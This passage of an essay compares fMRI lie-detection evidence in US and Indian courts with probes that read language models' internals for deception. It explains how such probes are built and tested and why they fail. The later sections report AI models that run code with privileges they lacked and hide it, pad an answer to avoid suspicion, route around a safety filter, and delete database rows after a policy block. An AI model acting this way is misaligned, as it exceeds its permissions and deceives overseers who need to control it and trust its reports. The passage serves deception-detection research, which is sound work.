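2. **Bolstering.** He wanted the scans only to make his own testimony more believable, and the Sixth Circuit had already called that use of lie tests highly prejudicial where the verdict depends on credibility.
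3. **No result for any single answer.** Laken could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, which would not help jurors who had to decide dozens of separate charges.

Stranch also counted the test's doubtful reliability here, since evidence that proves little does not have to be very misleading to fail.

At the hearing, the prosecutor had questioned Laken on the last of these grounds. He read out questions from the first scan and asked whether Semrau had answered each one truthfully. Laken replied that he didn't know. He described a man whose test result was "deceptive" and who then admitted lying on one question out of 20. So a single lie might be enough to fail someone, but Laken could not say how many lies a person could tell and still pass. Stranch observed that an overall pass was compatible with the verdict, because the jury found Semrau guilty of only a small part of what prosecutors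 alleged.

The objection about secrecy is sound for hidden repeats and questions written by one side, but weaker for a single scan. If the defence scans its client once, a pass is equally strong evidence whether or not the defence would have disclosed a failure, unless having nothing to lose makes a liar calmer and harder to catch. In this case the defence did not hide the failed scan, and that scan became one of the main reasons for excluding the others.

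### What the opinion left open

The Sixth Circuit reviewed the district court's decision only for abuse of discretion, and it could not consider research published after the hearing. Its ruling therefore rests on the science as it stood in May 2010. In a footnote, Stranch called fMRI lie detection "undoubtedly intriguing and, perhaps, a little scary". She wrote that the method, or a technology nobody had yet imagined, might one day be good enough for a trial judge to agree with Laken, who had said "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day." She added that the balance under Rule 403 might then favour admission.

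Researchers could do much of the missing work, such as testing older people and people who take medication, even if they could never run an experiment on defendants facing prison. Pham thought that with more testing, better standards and general acceptance, a court might admit the method even if nobody could measure its error rate in real life.

### Credibility as the jury's business

The outcome of *Wilson v. Corestaff*, a civil case in Brooklyn, did not depend on how good the scan was. A temporary employment agency had placed Cynette Wilson at an investment bank, where a bank employee faxed an offensive nude photo to her workstation. She said the agency stopped giving her assignments because she had complained. Her only witness to the alleged retaliation, Ronald Armstrong, said an agency employee had told him not to place her. Wilson wanted Laken to testify that a Cephos scan showed "to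 a very high probability" that Armstrong was telling the truth.

Miller refused the scan evidence on 14 May 2010, the second day of the Semrau hearing. New York allows expert testimony only on matters beyond the ordinary knowledge of jurors, and he held that the credibility of a witness is "a matter solely for the jury". Because the scan failed that test, he held that "no other inquiry is required". Stanford Law School reported that he did not need to decide whether the method was reliable. He added in his written opinion that even a cursory look at the scientific literature showed that the field had not accepted the method. He declined to hold a hearing on the science.

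Miller relied on a 1959 New York case in which the defence wanted an expert to testify that heroin addicts were not credible. The court feared that jurors would either lose sight of the real issues while the experts argued, or adopt an expert's opinion as their own. These fears are opposites, since jurors distracted by a dispute between experts are not deferring to one of them.

Federal prosecutors can make a similar argument against the polygraph. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 262* advises them to argue that even a reliable test, properly carried out, would not help jurors, who have always judged witnesses by their manner, their biases and the plausibility of their story. Frank Haist, a psychiatry professor who analysed Gary Smith's scans, took the opposite view in Laris (2012), *Debate on brain scans as lie detectors highlighted in Maryland murder trial*. He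 said that jurors would watch whether Smith sweated or looked nervous on the stand, and that the scan was "just another way he acts".

Haist has a point, because the argument assumes that jurors are good at judging witnesses, or at least that nothing should improve on them. But accuracy is not the argument's only basis. Many people want fellow citizens, not a machine, to decide whom to believe in a criminal trial. An accurate lie detector would threaten that more than a poor one, so this objection grows stronger as tests improve, unlike objections about error rates. Miller treated the jury's role as a complete bar. The Sixth Circuit counted it as one reason among several, which left open the possibility of admitting a better test.

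### Disagreement among experts

Gary Smith, a former Army Ranger, was awaiting a second trial for the 2006 shooting of his roommate and fellow Ranger, Michael McQueen. Smith said McQueen had killed himself, but Smith had given detectives three different accounts of the night and had thrown the gun into a lake. Maryland's highest court had overturned his first conviction because the trial judge had wrongly kept out testimony about McQueen's state of mind.

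The company No Lie MRI arranged the scans. Technicians told Smith to lie about some facts of his military service, such as whether he had served in Iraq, and asked him whether he had shot McQueen. Haist compared the two sets of images and concluded that the images from Smith's answers about McQueen did not look like the images from his lies. He would not go further, saying, "The MRI is not a truth machine." Huizenga, the company executive, told VICE that the scans showed Smith's innocence "beyond a shadow of a doubt".

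Judge Eric Johnson heard three days of testimony in 2012, whereas Miller had heard none. The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps told him there was "no evidence" that the scans could reveal a self-serving lie in real life. Anthony Wagner, a Stanford neuroscientist called by the prosecution, said it was premature to use them in court. The defence cited an experiment by Giorgio Ganis because the scans were perfectly accurate with cooperative volunteers, and the prosecution cited it because trained volunteers easily defeated them. Johnson called the subject "absolutely fascinating" but ruled against Smith, saying, "These are brilliant people, and they don't agree." His written reason, which Wagner and colleagues quote, was that the method "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community".

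Wagner and Raichle, who testified for the government in *Smith* and *Semrau*, both helped write that brief. The account of the science that judges and lawyers often read therefore comes partly from one side's expert witnesses, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Under *Frye*, Johnson did not need to decide who was right, because the disagreement was enough to exclude the scans. Haist complained that jurors were still allowed to hear experts draw opposite conclusions from blood spatter analysis, a method he considered highly questionable. Older techniques can benefit from having entered the courts before judges examined them closely. Gary Gibson, a law professor, thinks this history made judges more cautious about new ones. He told VICE that courts had admitted "a boatload of unreliable science", such as FBI comparisons of hair and bullet lead.

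A second jury convicted Smith in 2012, and an appeals court overturned that verdict too. In 2015, before a planned third trial, his lawyer asked for a new hearing on the scans, and the court refused. PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court* reports that the case ended with an Alford plea, in which a defendant maintains his innocence but accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict him. Gibson expected the method to reach court first through a civil case, where only money is at stake, and thought that one willing judge would be enough. *Wilson* was a civil case, but the court still refused the scan.

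Cephos advertised that it had "presented fMRI evidence in court". Laken said at the Semrau hearing that he knew of one such occasion, a challenge to a conviction in South Carolina. Pham could not tell how that court had used the testimony and saw no sign that anyone had contested it.

### Brain evidence that courts do hear

Parties bring brain evidence to US courts often enough that the judges' handbook has a chapter on it, the *Reference Guide on Neuroscience*. A scan may show an injury in a claim for damages, or dementia in a defendant who may not be fit to stand trial. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen write that structural scans are now almost always present in death-penalty cases, and that MRI evidence that teenagers' frontal lobes are immature helped end the death penalty for minors in some US states.

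These uses avoid most of the problems in *Semrau*. Doctors have often been able to check structural scans by operating or by following the patient. The expert testifies about a medical condition, which jurors cannot see, and leaves them to decide whether the patient is truthful. Even a judge who would exclude a scan at trial may consider it at sentencing. The Federal Rules of Evidence, including Rules 702 and 403, do not apply to ordinary federal sentencing, and a defendant facing execution has a constitutional right to present mitigating evidence.

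fMRI itself is not barred. Lawyers have offered it to show impaired brain function, including in a 2012 federal appeal, *Turner v. Epps*, that Stranch cites. But the further an expert goes from the anatomy towards a conclusion about behaviour, the more resistance there is. In 2017 Maryland's highest court approved the exclusion of a neuropsychologist's testimony about the effects of a traumatic brain injury in a murder case, as Justia's *Savage v. State* (2017) summarises. The testimony had failed the same general-acceptance test as Smith's scans.

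Brain scans can face the same difficulty in injury claims. In a New York case on FindLaw, a couple suing over a car accident asked the court to declare that scientists generally accept diffusion tensor imaging, a kind of MRI that maps the brain's wiring, for showing mild brain injury. They probably would not have needed to ask if courts routinely admitted it.

### India's brain test

Courts in India accepted a brain-based test as evidence against a suspect. Forensic laboratories there used Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature profiling (BEOS), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The suspect sits silently and listens to statements about the crime. Software then looks for patterns that its developers attribute to remembering an experience rather than only having heard about it.

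In June 2008 a court in Pune sentenced Aditi Sharma to life in prison for poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. The judge treated her result on the BEOS test as support for the other evidence. *Visions of Deception* (Moriarty, 2009) has a section that covers criticism of BEOS and of a similar American test, "brain fingerprinting".

India's Supreme Court ended this use in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* on 5 May 2010, nine days before the ruling in *Wilson*. The judges held that forcing anyone to undergo a polygraph, an EEG-based test or questioning under sedative drugs violates the constitutional protections for personal liberty and against self-incrimination. That reasoning would not have helped the lawyers who opposed the scans in the American cases, because Semrau, Armstrong and Smith had all agreed to the test.

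The Indian court also ruled that even voluntary test results are not admissible by themselves, because the person tested has no conscious control over the responses. Police may still present other evidence in court, such as a weapon, that a voluntary test helped them find. Companies that sell brain-based lie tests promote the lack of conscious control as the tests' main advantage over a suspect's statements, but the court in *Selvi* treated it as a reason to exclude the results.

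## What a model's internals can show about deception

The appeals court in *Semrau* refused the brain scans partly because nobody knew how often the test was wrong outside the laboratory. Researchers can measure a deception probe's error rates much more easily by running it on thousands of a model's replies. In early 2025 one team reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. The figure fell to 73% when other researchers corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. On other kinds of lie, similar probes have done little better than guessing.

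### Four meanings of "deceptive"

Suppose a coding assistant tells its user that all the tests passed, although two of them failed. Someone who calls the assistant deceptive could be making any of four claims:

1. The statement is false.
2. The model's internals mark the statement as false.
3. The model produced the falsehood in order to mislead the user.
4. The model has a standing tendency to mislead people.

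A log of the tests is enough to show that the statement is false, without anyone looking inside the model. But a false statement alone doesn't show deception, because models often get things wrong by accident.

To show that the internals mark the statement as false, researchers need evidence of what the model "believes", their shorthand for what it would normally give as the truth. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence. The text in front of the model may clearly state the fact, as the test log does. The model may state the fact when it has no reason to say otherwise. Or its developers may have trained it on material that it could have learned only by taking the fact as true. A probe offers another kind of evidence by reading the model's activations as it replies. Some cases fall between belief and disbelief. Anthropic's *System Card*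 (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

A model may produce a falsehood in order to mislead or for some other reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) approaches this distinction with a scale that two researchers devised for animals. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, when it has only learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. One way to test the dog is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

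Researchers can run the same kind of test on models by changing what the model knows about its listener and checking whether the falsehood changes too. The coding assistant might stop claiming success once the user mentions that she is about to run the tests herself. If it makes the claim whatever she says, habit is a likelier explanation than a plan to mislead. Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind think habit also explains the behavior of a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. A probe reading from a single reply cannot settle whether a model planned to mislead, because it includes no comparison between listeners.

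Evidence that a model has a standing tendency to deceive has to come from many replies in many situations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of several tools for auditing a model, useful even if it only picks up general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support statements that would clear a model, such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, think current methods are far from supporting such statements.

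A model can also mislead someone using only true statements, which a detector of known falsehoods would miss. And if the model has its facts wrong, a statement it believes is false may be true.

### How researchers train and test a probe

The probe with the 96% result comes from a February 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it and describe the steps:

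1. The researchers take simple factual statements and put each one after two different instructions, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to deceive.
2. They cut the last five words off each statement and record the model's activations, at one layer, for the last five tokens that remain.
3. They train a simple classifier to tell the activations recorded under the honest instruction from those recorded under the deceptive one.
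4. To test a new reply, they score its tokens with the classifier and average the scores.
5. They run the probe on ordinary answers to everyday requests and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them.

The same statement appears under both instructions, so the classifier can't succeed by learning which statements are false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes this as a shift from detecting the lie to detecting the intent to lie. Setting the threshold on everyday requests keeps the false-alarm rate at about 1% for similar requests, but the rate may be quite different when users ask about crime, medicine or the model itself.

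Researchers summarise the results with two measures. The AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a particular threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. A probe can have a high AUROC but poor balanced accuracy if it ranks replies correctly but its threshold is too high or too low.

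The 2025 probe scored an AUROC above 0.96 on tests including one about insider trading. In that test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip and may trade on it against company policy. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. The reported sensitivity was at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work with a corrected threshold and found a sensitivity of 73.2%.

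### Different kinds of lie

A probe that works on the lies its makers chose may fail on others. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench to test this. It contains 72,863 honest and lying replies, in seven sets, from four models whose internals anyone can download. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard probes perform close to chance on most of the sets at the 1% threshold.

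In the hardest set, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On one model, the collection's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When researchers used a middle layer instead, the probe ranked the replies well but still detected none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

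A good score on this set would not prove much either, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami's team therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Several detectors that had seemed to work did no better on these than patterns chosen at random.

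The team then built a detector for this problem. They asked a model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and wrote the same denial into its reply each time. Because the wording is identical, the average difference in activations between the two groups should reflect whether the model knows the answer. The detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. When the team set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each set, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

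Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes can detect lies that come from a model's training rather than from an instruction. They first prompted 31 models of very different sizes to lie, and probes generally detected lies better in the more capable models. They then built 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. One type assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes *je suis allée*, the feminine form.

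On the models trained to lie, the balanced accuracy of the 2025 probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies, a score of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies. A newer probe, which measures the model's internals as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which made the lies easier for the judge to detect.

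*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggests one explanation, that probes respond to something that often accompanies deception and not to deception itself. Al Zami's team cites studies in which probes had learned to react to negation, writing style, how predictable a text was, or scenarios that merely involved deception. Another possible explanation in the paper is that researchers trained the probes on too narrow a range of examples, a problem they could fix.

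### Larger probes and hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to improve deception detection with more data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 conversations, from quiz answers to deception games, and trained probes that could read several layers and many tokens at once. Before scoring a conversation, they often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

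Their most striking test used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though one of them did have it. The team removed the written reasoning so that nothing in the text showed which model was lying, and the probe still told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. It did nearly as well on false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. All four types of probe scored at least 98% on that test for every model but the smallest.

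The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 81% and 83% for two that concealed the user's gender, and only 63% for one that deliberately underperformed at maths. The team argues that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal unless the conversation contains an example of the behaviour. When they included one, the AUROC rose to 93%.

These results are much better than the institute's, but they don't show that researchers need probes to catch such lies. The team also measured how much probability each model gave to admitting that it had lied rather than denying it. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The team had kept only the lies that an AI judge could identify from the written reasoning, so the tests left out the most ambiguous cases.

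The probe did worst on a model that the team had trained to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. With free-account users, it caught only 2% of the denials at the same false-alarm rate. The team suggests that the model adopts a different persona for free accounts, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, those denials were not lies, and the probe was correct not to flag them. But a developer who tested the model only with a free account would have missed that it misleads business customers.

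The next table converts the error rates into likelihood ratios, using the same formulas as for the brain scans.

| Test | Lies caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 96 | 25 |
| 2025 probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73% | 1% | 73 | 3.7 |
| Best detector in the comparison by Al Zami and colleagues | 47% | 1% | 47 | 1.9 |
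| Bird Labs model, business customer | 94% | 2% | 47 | 16 |
| Bird Labs model, free account | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

On these figures, a flag is often strong evidence of a lie, but a pass may be only weak evidence of honesty. The correction to the 2025 probe reduced the weight of a flag by about a quarter and the weight of a pass by 85%.

### The problem of ground truth

In a mock theft, the experimenter knows who took the ring, and so who is lying about it. A researcher can instruct a model to say something false without knowing whether the model is lying in the sense that matters. Smith and colleagues found three problems with the examples researchers use.

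A model's apparent deception may be a reflex. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which fooled a monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

Another problem is role-play. In one scenario from a standard honesty test, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has been breached, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which the test counts as a lie. But its reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. When Smith's team asked the model who was likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider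 trading test may have the same flaw, because the model plays a character throughout.

The prompt may also change what the model believes, and a model that says something false but believes it isn't lying. When Smith's team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity so firmly that they concluded its beliefs about itself had probably changed. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

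Mislabelled training examples can make a probe flag honest models or miss deception. If the examples label role-play as deception, the probe may learn to flag models that are only writing fiction. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on what it calls "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If people fail to notice real deception and label it honest, the probe may learn to classify it as honest too.

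Researchers have several partial ways around the problem. Testing for known falsehoods, as Hollinsworth's team does, avoids having to establish intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They can also use the model's written reasoning to label its responses as honest or deceptive, which works when the model writes down its intention to deceive. But any deception it doesn't write down gets labelled honest, so a probe might learn to detect only the deception that the model puts in writing.

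A model trained to lie may not believe what it denies. Cooney's team examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were trained to deny. Researchers had trained one earlier model to treat its user as a woman and deny knowing this, yet in new situations it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. If a model doesn't hold the belief, its denial is honest. A probe that classifies the denial as honest is then correct, but the test counts it as a miss, which may have made some probes look worse than they are.

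To test a lie detector, researchers need cases in which a model is known to believe what it denies. Establishing that belief is already a kind of lie detection, so the tests leave out any lie that no existing method can detect. Those lies matter most if a developer wants to clear a model of deception.

### Signs of concealment in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each new model. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how staff monitored the model's internals during training. They regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and flagged any in which a feature they had linked to a concept such as deception was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A flag meant that the activity was unusual, not that the model had deceived anyone. Software then removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only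 reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

Anthropic also examined two cases in which early versions of the model had covered up wrongdoing. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and made the code disable itself afterwards. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files tidy. As it worked, features labelled "strategic manipulation" and concealment were active. Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into short English text, and it described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

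In the other case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, the model searched too broadly and saw the answer. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid suspicion. The internal evidence counted both for and against the model. Features linked to manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it chose the margin, but no worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had seen the answer by accident.

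The internals supported a conclusion that a careful reader could have reached from the transcripts alone. In the first case the model called its plan "sneaky", and in the second it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Internal readings sometimes conflict. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Features linked to secrecy and evasion were active, but the English descriptions suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. People accusing or defending the model could each cite the readings that supported their case.

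Anthropic warns that the tool behind the descriptions may invent details. It treats a concept as solid evidence of what the activations represent only if the concept appears consistently in the tool's output. It also stresses that the cover-ups were rare and came from earlier versions, and that it has not seen this behaviour in the final model. TechRadar made a stronger claim, that Claude Mythos seemed to be reasoning strategically and then hiding its actions from the user.

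In July 2026 Anthropic used a similar tool on an early version of Claude Opus 5. When the model made up facts, the descriptions indicated that it represented them as made up, which is evidence that it was not just mistaken. In another case, after a policy block stopped it from deleting rows in a live database, the model used a workaround without asking the user. Just before it did so, the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, though nothing in the transcript shows this. If that reading is right, the model was wrong about its permission rather than knowingly disobeying. That would count in its favour if someone accused it of deception, but it would not make the deletion safer.

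Anthropic ran this analysis mostly on transcripts that its other monitoring had already flagged, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. Anthropic acknowledges that a clever enough model might fool its assessments by hiding its intentions, and a monitored model's internals might come to mislead the people who read them.

### A million replies

Suppose a company runs a probe on a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 95% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

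| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or 0.94%. The same base-rate problem made the mock-sabotage scan useless for screening, although this probe is far more accurate. Such a low rate of deception is plausible. Anthropic's monitoring found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs (fewer than 100 in a million).

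Catching more lies would barely help, because even if the probe caught all 100, just under 1% of its flags would be right. Cutting false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the share of correct flags to 49%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the company would need to test the probe on about 30,000 honest replies to the kinds of questions users ask and get no false alarms.

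Nearly every reply that passes the probe is honest, mainly because deception is rare. Only 100 in a million replies are deceptive, so a probe that passed every reply would still be right about 99.99% of them. A company that advertised that figure would not be telling the public how good its probe is.

Flags from more than one probe can be much stronger evidence if the probes' errors are independent. Suppose a second probe has the same error rates as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. About 90 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones would be flagged by both probes, so 47% of the replies flagged twice would be deceptive. With a third such probe, about 99% of the replies flagged by all three would be deceptive. But if the second probe also wrongly flags half of the honest replies that the first one does, fewer than 2% of the replies flagged by both would be deceptive. Probes trained on similar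 data probably share many of their mistakes. Running the same probe again on the same activations adds no evidence, because it gives the same score.

Several flags in one conversation are also hard to interpret. In a conversation with 200 honest replies, the probe would raise two false alarms on average, so 20 flags would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But if the user is writing a crime novel with the model, the novel alone could set off all 20.

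Interventions can also narrow down the flags. Suppose researchers weaken the pattern that the probe detected and regenerate each flagged reply, and the suspect statement disappears from 80% of the deceptive replies and 5% of the false alarms. Keeping only the replies where the statement disappeared would leave 76 deceptive replies and 500 honest ones, so 13% of the remaining flags would be right.

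However, interventions can give confusing results. In a session where Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it hadn't been given, Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code. The model searched less and refused more often. Anthropic thinks such features may represent both the forbidden act and the fact that it is wrong. An active "deception" feature could therefore help keep a model from deceiving.

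Behavioural evidence can change the calculation more than any of this. Suppose the company first compares the model's statements with records of its actions, and finds 1,000 replies that the records contradict. If 80 of these are deceptive and the rest are honest mistakes, the probe would flag 76 of the deceptive replies and about 9 of the others, so 89% of its flags would be right. This assumes that the probe is no more likely to flag an honest mistake than any other honest reply, which the company would need to check. Using the probe only on these 1,000 replies would also miss the 20 deceptive replies that no record contradicts.

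After an incident, investigators usually have one disputed reply and some reason for suspicion. If they think a lie and an honest mistake are equally likely, a flag from this probe raises the chance of a lie to 99%, and a pass lowers it to 5%. With the corrected figures for the 2025 probe, a flag still raises it to 99%, but a pass lowers it only to 21%.

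## Where the comparison with brain scans holds and where it fails

Evidence from inside a model shares several weaknesses with an fMRI lie test, as the argument from the brain-scan precedent assumes. In both fields, researchers label a pattern of activity with a word such as "lying", sometimes find patterns that aren't there, test their methods on artificial lies, and often have a stake in the result. But anyone who has the model can record its activations exactly, repeat the run, change an internal state and build test cases, whereas a neuroscientist can do very little of this with a defendant.

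### From a pattern to the word "lying"

Science News' *Trawling the brain* compares reverse inference to concluding that a crying baby must be hungry. The insula, a brain region, is active when people judge fairness, but also when they feel pain, taste food, speak or remember. In 2007 a team led by Marco Iacoboni scanned undecided voters and wrote in the New York Times that activity in one region showed they were "battling unacknowledged impulses to like Mrs. Clinton". Seventeen neuroscientists replied that the team had gone too far. Iacoboni answered that reverse inference is useful as long as readers treat it as probabilistic.

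A feature labelled "deception" has the same problem, because the label only describes what researchers noticed when the feature was active. AI researchers can at least measure how bad the problem is, by running the model on millions of texts and counting how often the feature is active in texts that involve no deception.

In another way, deception is harder to infer from internal evidence for a model than for a person. A court can assume that a defendant is capable of lying, so it only has to ask whether he did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard philosophical definitions, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief in someone, and to lie is to assert something you don't believe. A model can therefore deceive only if it has intentions, and lie only if it has beliefs, and it is highly controversial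 whether even the most advanced models have either. If we instead called a model deceptive whenever it reliably misleads its users, its behaviour would settle the question and we would not need evidence from inside it.

Researchers have instead looked for internal states that work like beliefs. Early studies, including *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state can carry information without being a belief. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use it. On their view, a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce behaviour that fits its content. Other researchers responded by changing such states and checking whether the model's answers changed to match. Levinstein and Herrmann now treat belief as a matter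 of degree, which is hard to convey in a headline about a lying model.

Even a correct label for a mechanism can leave out whether it is misconduct. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. The first hides from regulators that the model can write malware, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A probe for concealment might flag all three, though only the first is misconduct.

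### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional situations, and read it the standard instructions for volunteers. A common type of analysis then found an area of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs.

The analysis went wrong because it ran a separate statistical test on every voxel. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and noise passes the test one time in 1,000, about 50 voxels will pass by chance, and a few that happen to be neighbours will look like an active region. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false voxel below 5% would then require a test that noise passes only one time in a million. When Bennett's team reanalysed the salmon scan with a check against chance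 results, the active area disappeared.

Scans of living volunteers have led to similar mistakes. Science News describes a study that found 13 brain regions in which men and women differed during a language task. The researchers then shuffled the volunteers into random groups and found 14 regions that differed between those groups. Another team checked the fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and 42% contained some form of circular analysis. A typical example is picking the voxels that respond most strongly and then using the same data to measure how strongly they respond.

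An investigator looking inside a model has far more to search than the 50,000 voxels of a brain scan. In a model with 30 million features, a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 30,000 features by chance, and some of those would probably have incriminating labels. Choosing the relevant features before looking at the incident avoids most of this problem.

### Patterns in untrained networks

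A neural network starts out with random internal settings, called weights, and training adjusts them. Before training, it has learned nothing, so it can play the part of the dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects studies in which standard methods gave plausible results on random networks:

- **Feature attribution** highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. The highlighted pictures still looked sensible after researchers randomised the weights.
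- **Probes** recovered information with high accuracy from random networks.
- **Sparse autoencoders**, the algorithms that search activations for features, found features in random networks that seemed to have a clear meaning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) takes its title from this problem.
- **Circuit discovery** looks for the part of a network that does a particular job, and found such parts in random networks.
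- **Causal abstraction** matches the steps inside a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm, and found matches in random networks too.

The paper includes a small demonstration with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers randomised BERT's weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trained a probe that told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

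A dead salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, so the active area was noise. But a random network receives the words of the review and scrambles them without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up traces of a word like "terrible". A correction for the number of tests removes results that come from noise, but it would not remove this one. Similarly, a deception probe could do better than guessing by detecting the wording of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out.

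### Comparing a model with scrambled copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this:

1. Run the method on the real model and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make copies of the network with the same structure but random weights, and run the whole method again on each copy.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real model, add one, and divide by the number of copies plus one.

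The result is a p-value, which is small if random networks rarely match the real one. If none of 100 random networks matches it, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies, though the later layers came closer. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The third task used a small model called Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe explained about 45% of the variation before the names went through any of the model's layers, and about 38% after they went through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones,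 and the difference was clear by the end, so the model had learned something about geography beyond the information already in the names.

Versions of the test that take less computation shuffle the labels or randomise only part of the network, without training a new model. Neuroscientists can shuffle labels too, as the language study did, but they can't make a copy of a defendant's brain with random connections.

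Passing this test does not show that a probe's label is right. A mislabelled probe that actually detects role-play would probably pass, because an untrained network cannot recognise role-play. The paper calls removing dead-salmon results a "low bar".

### Artificial lies

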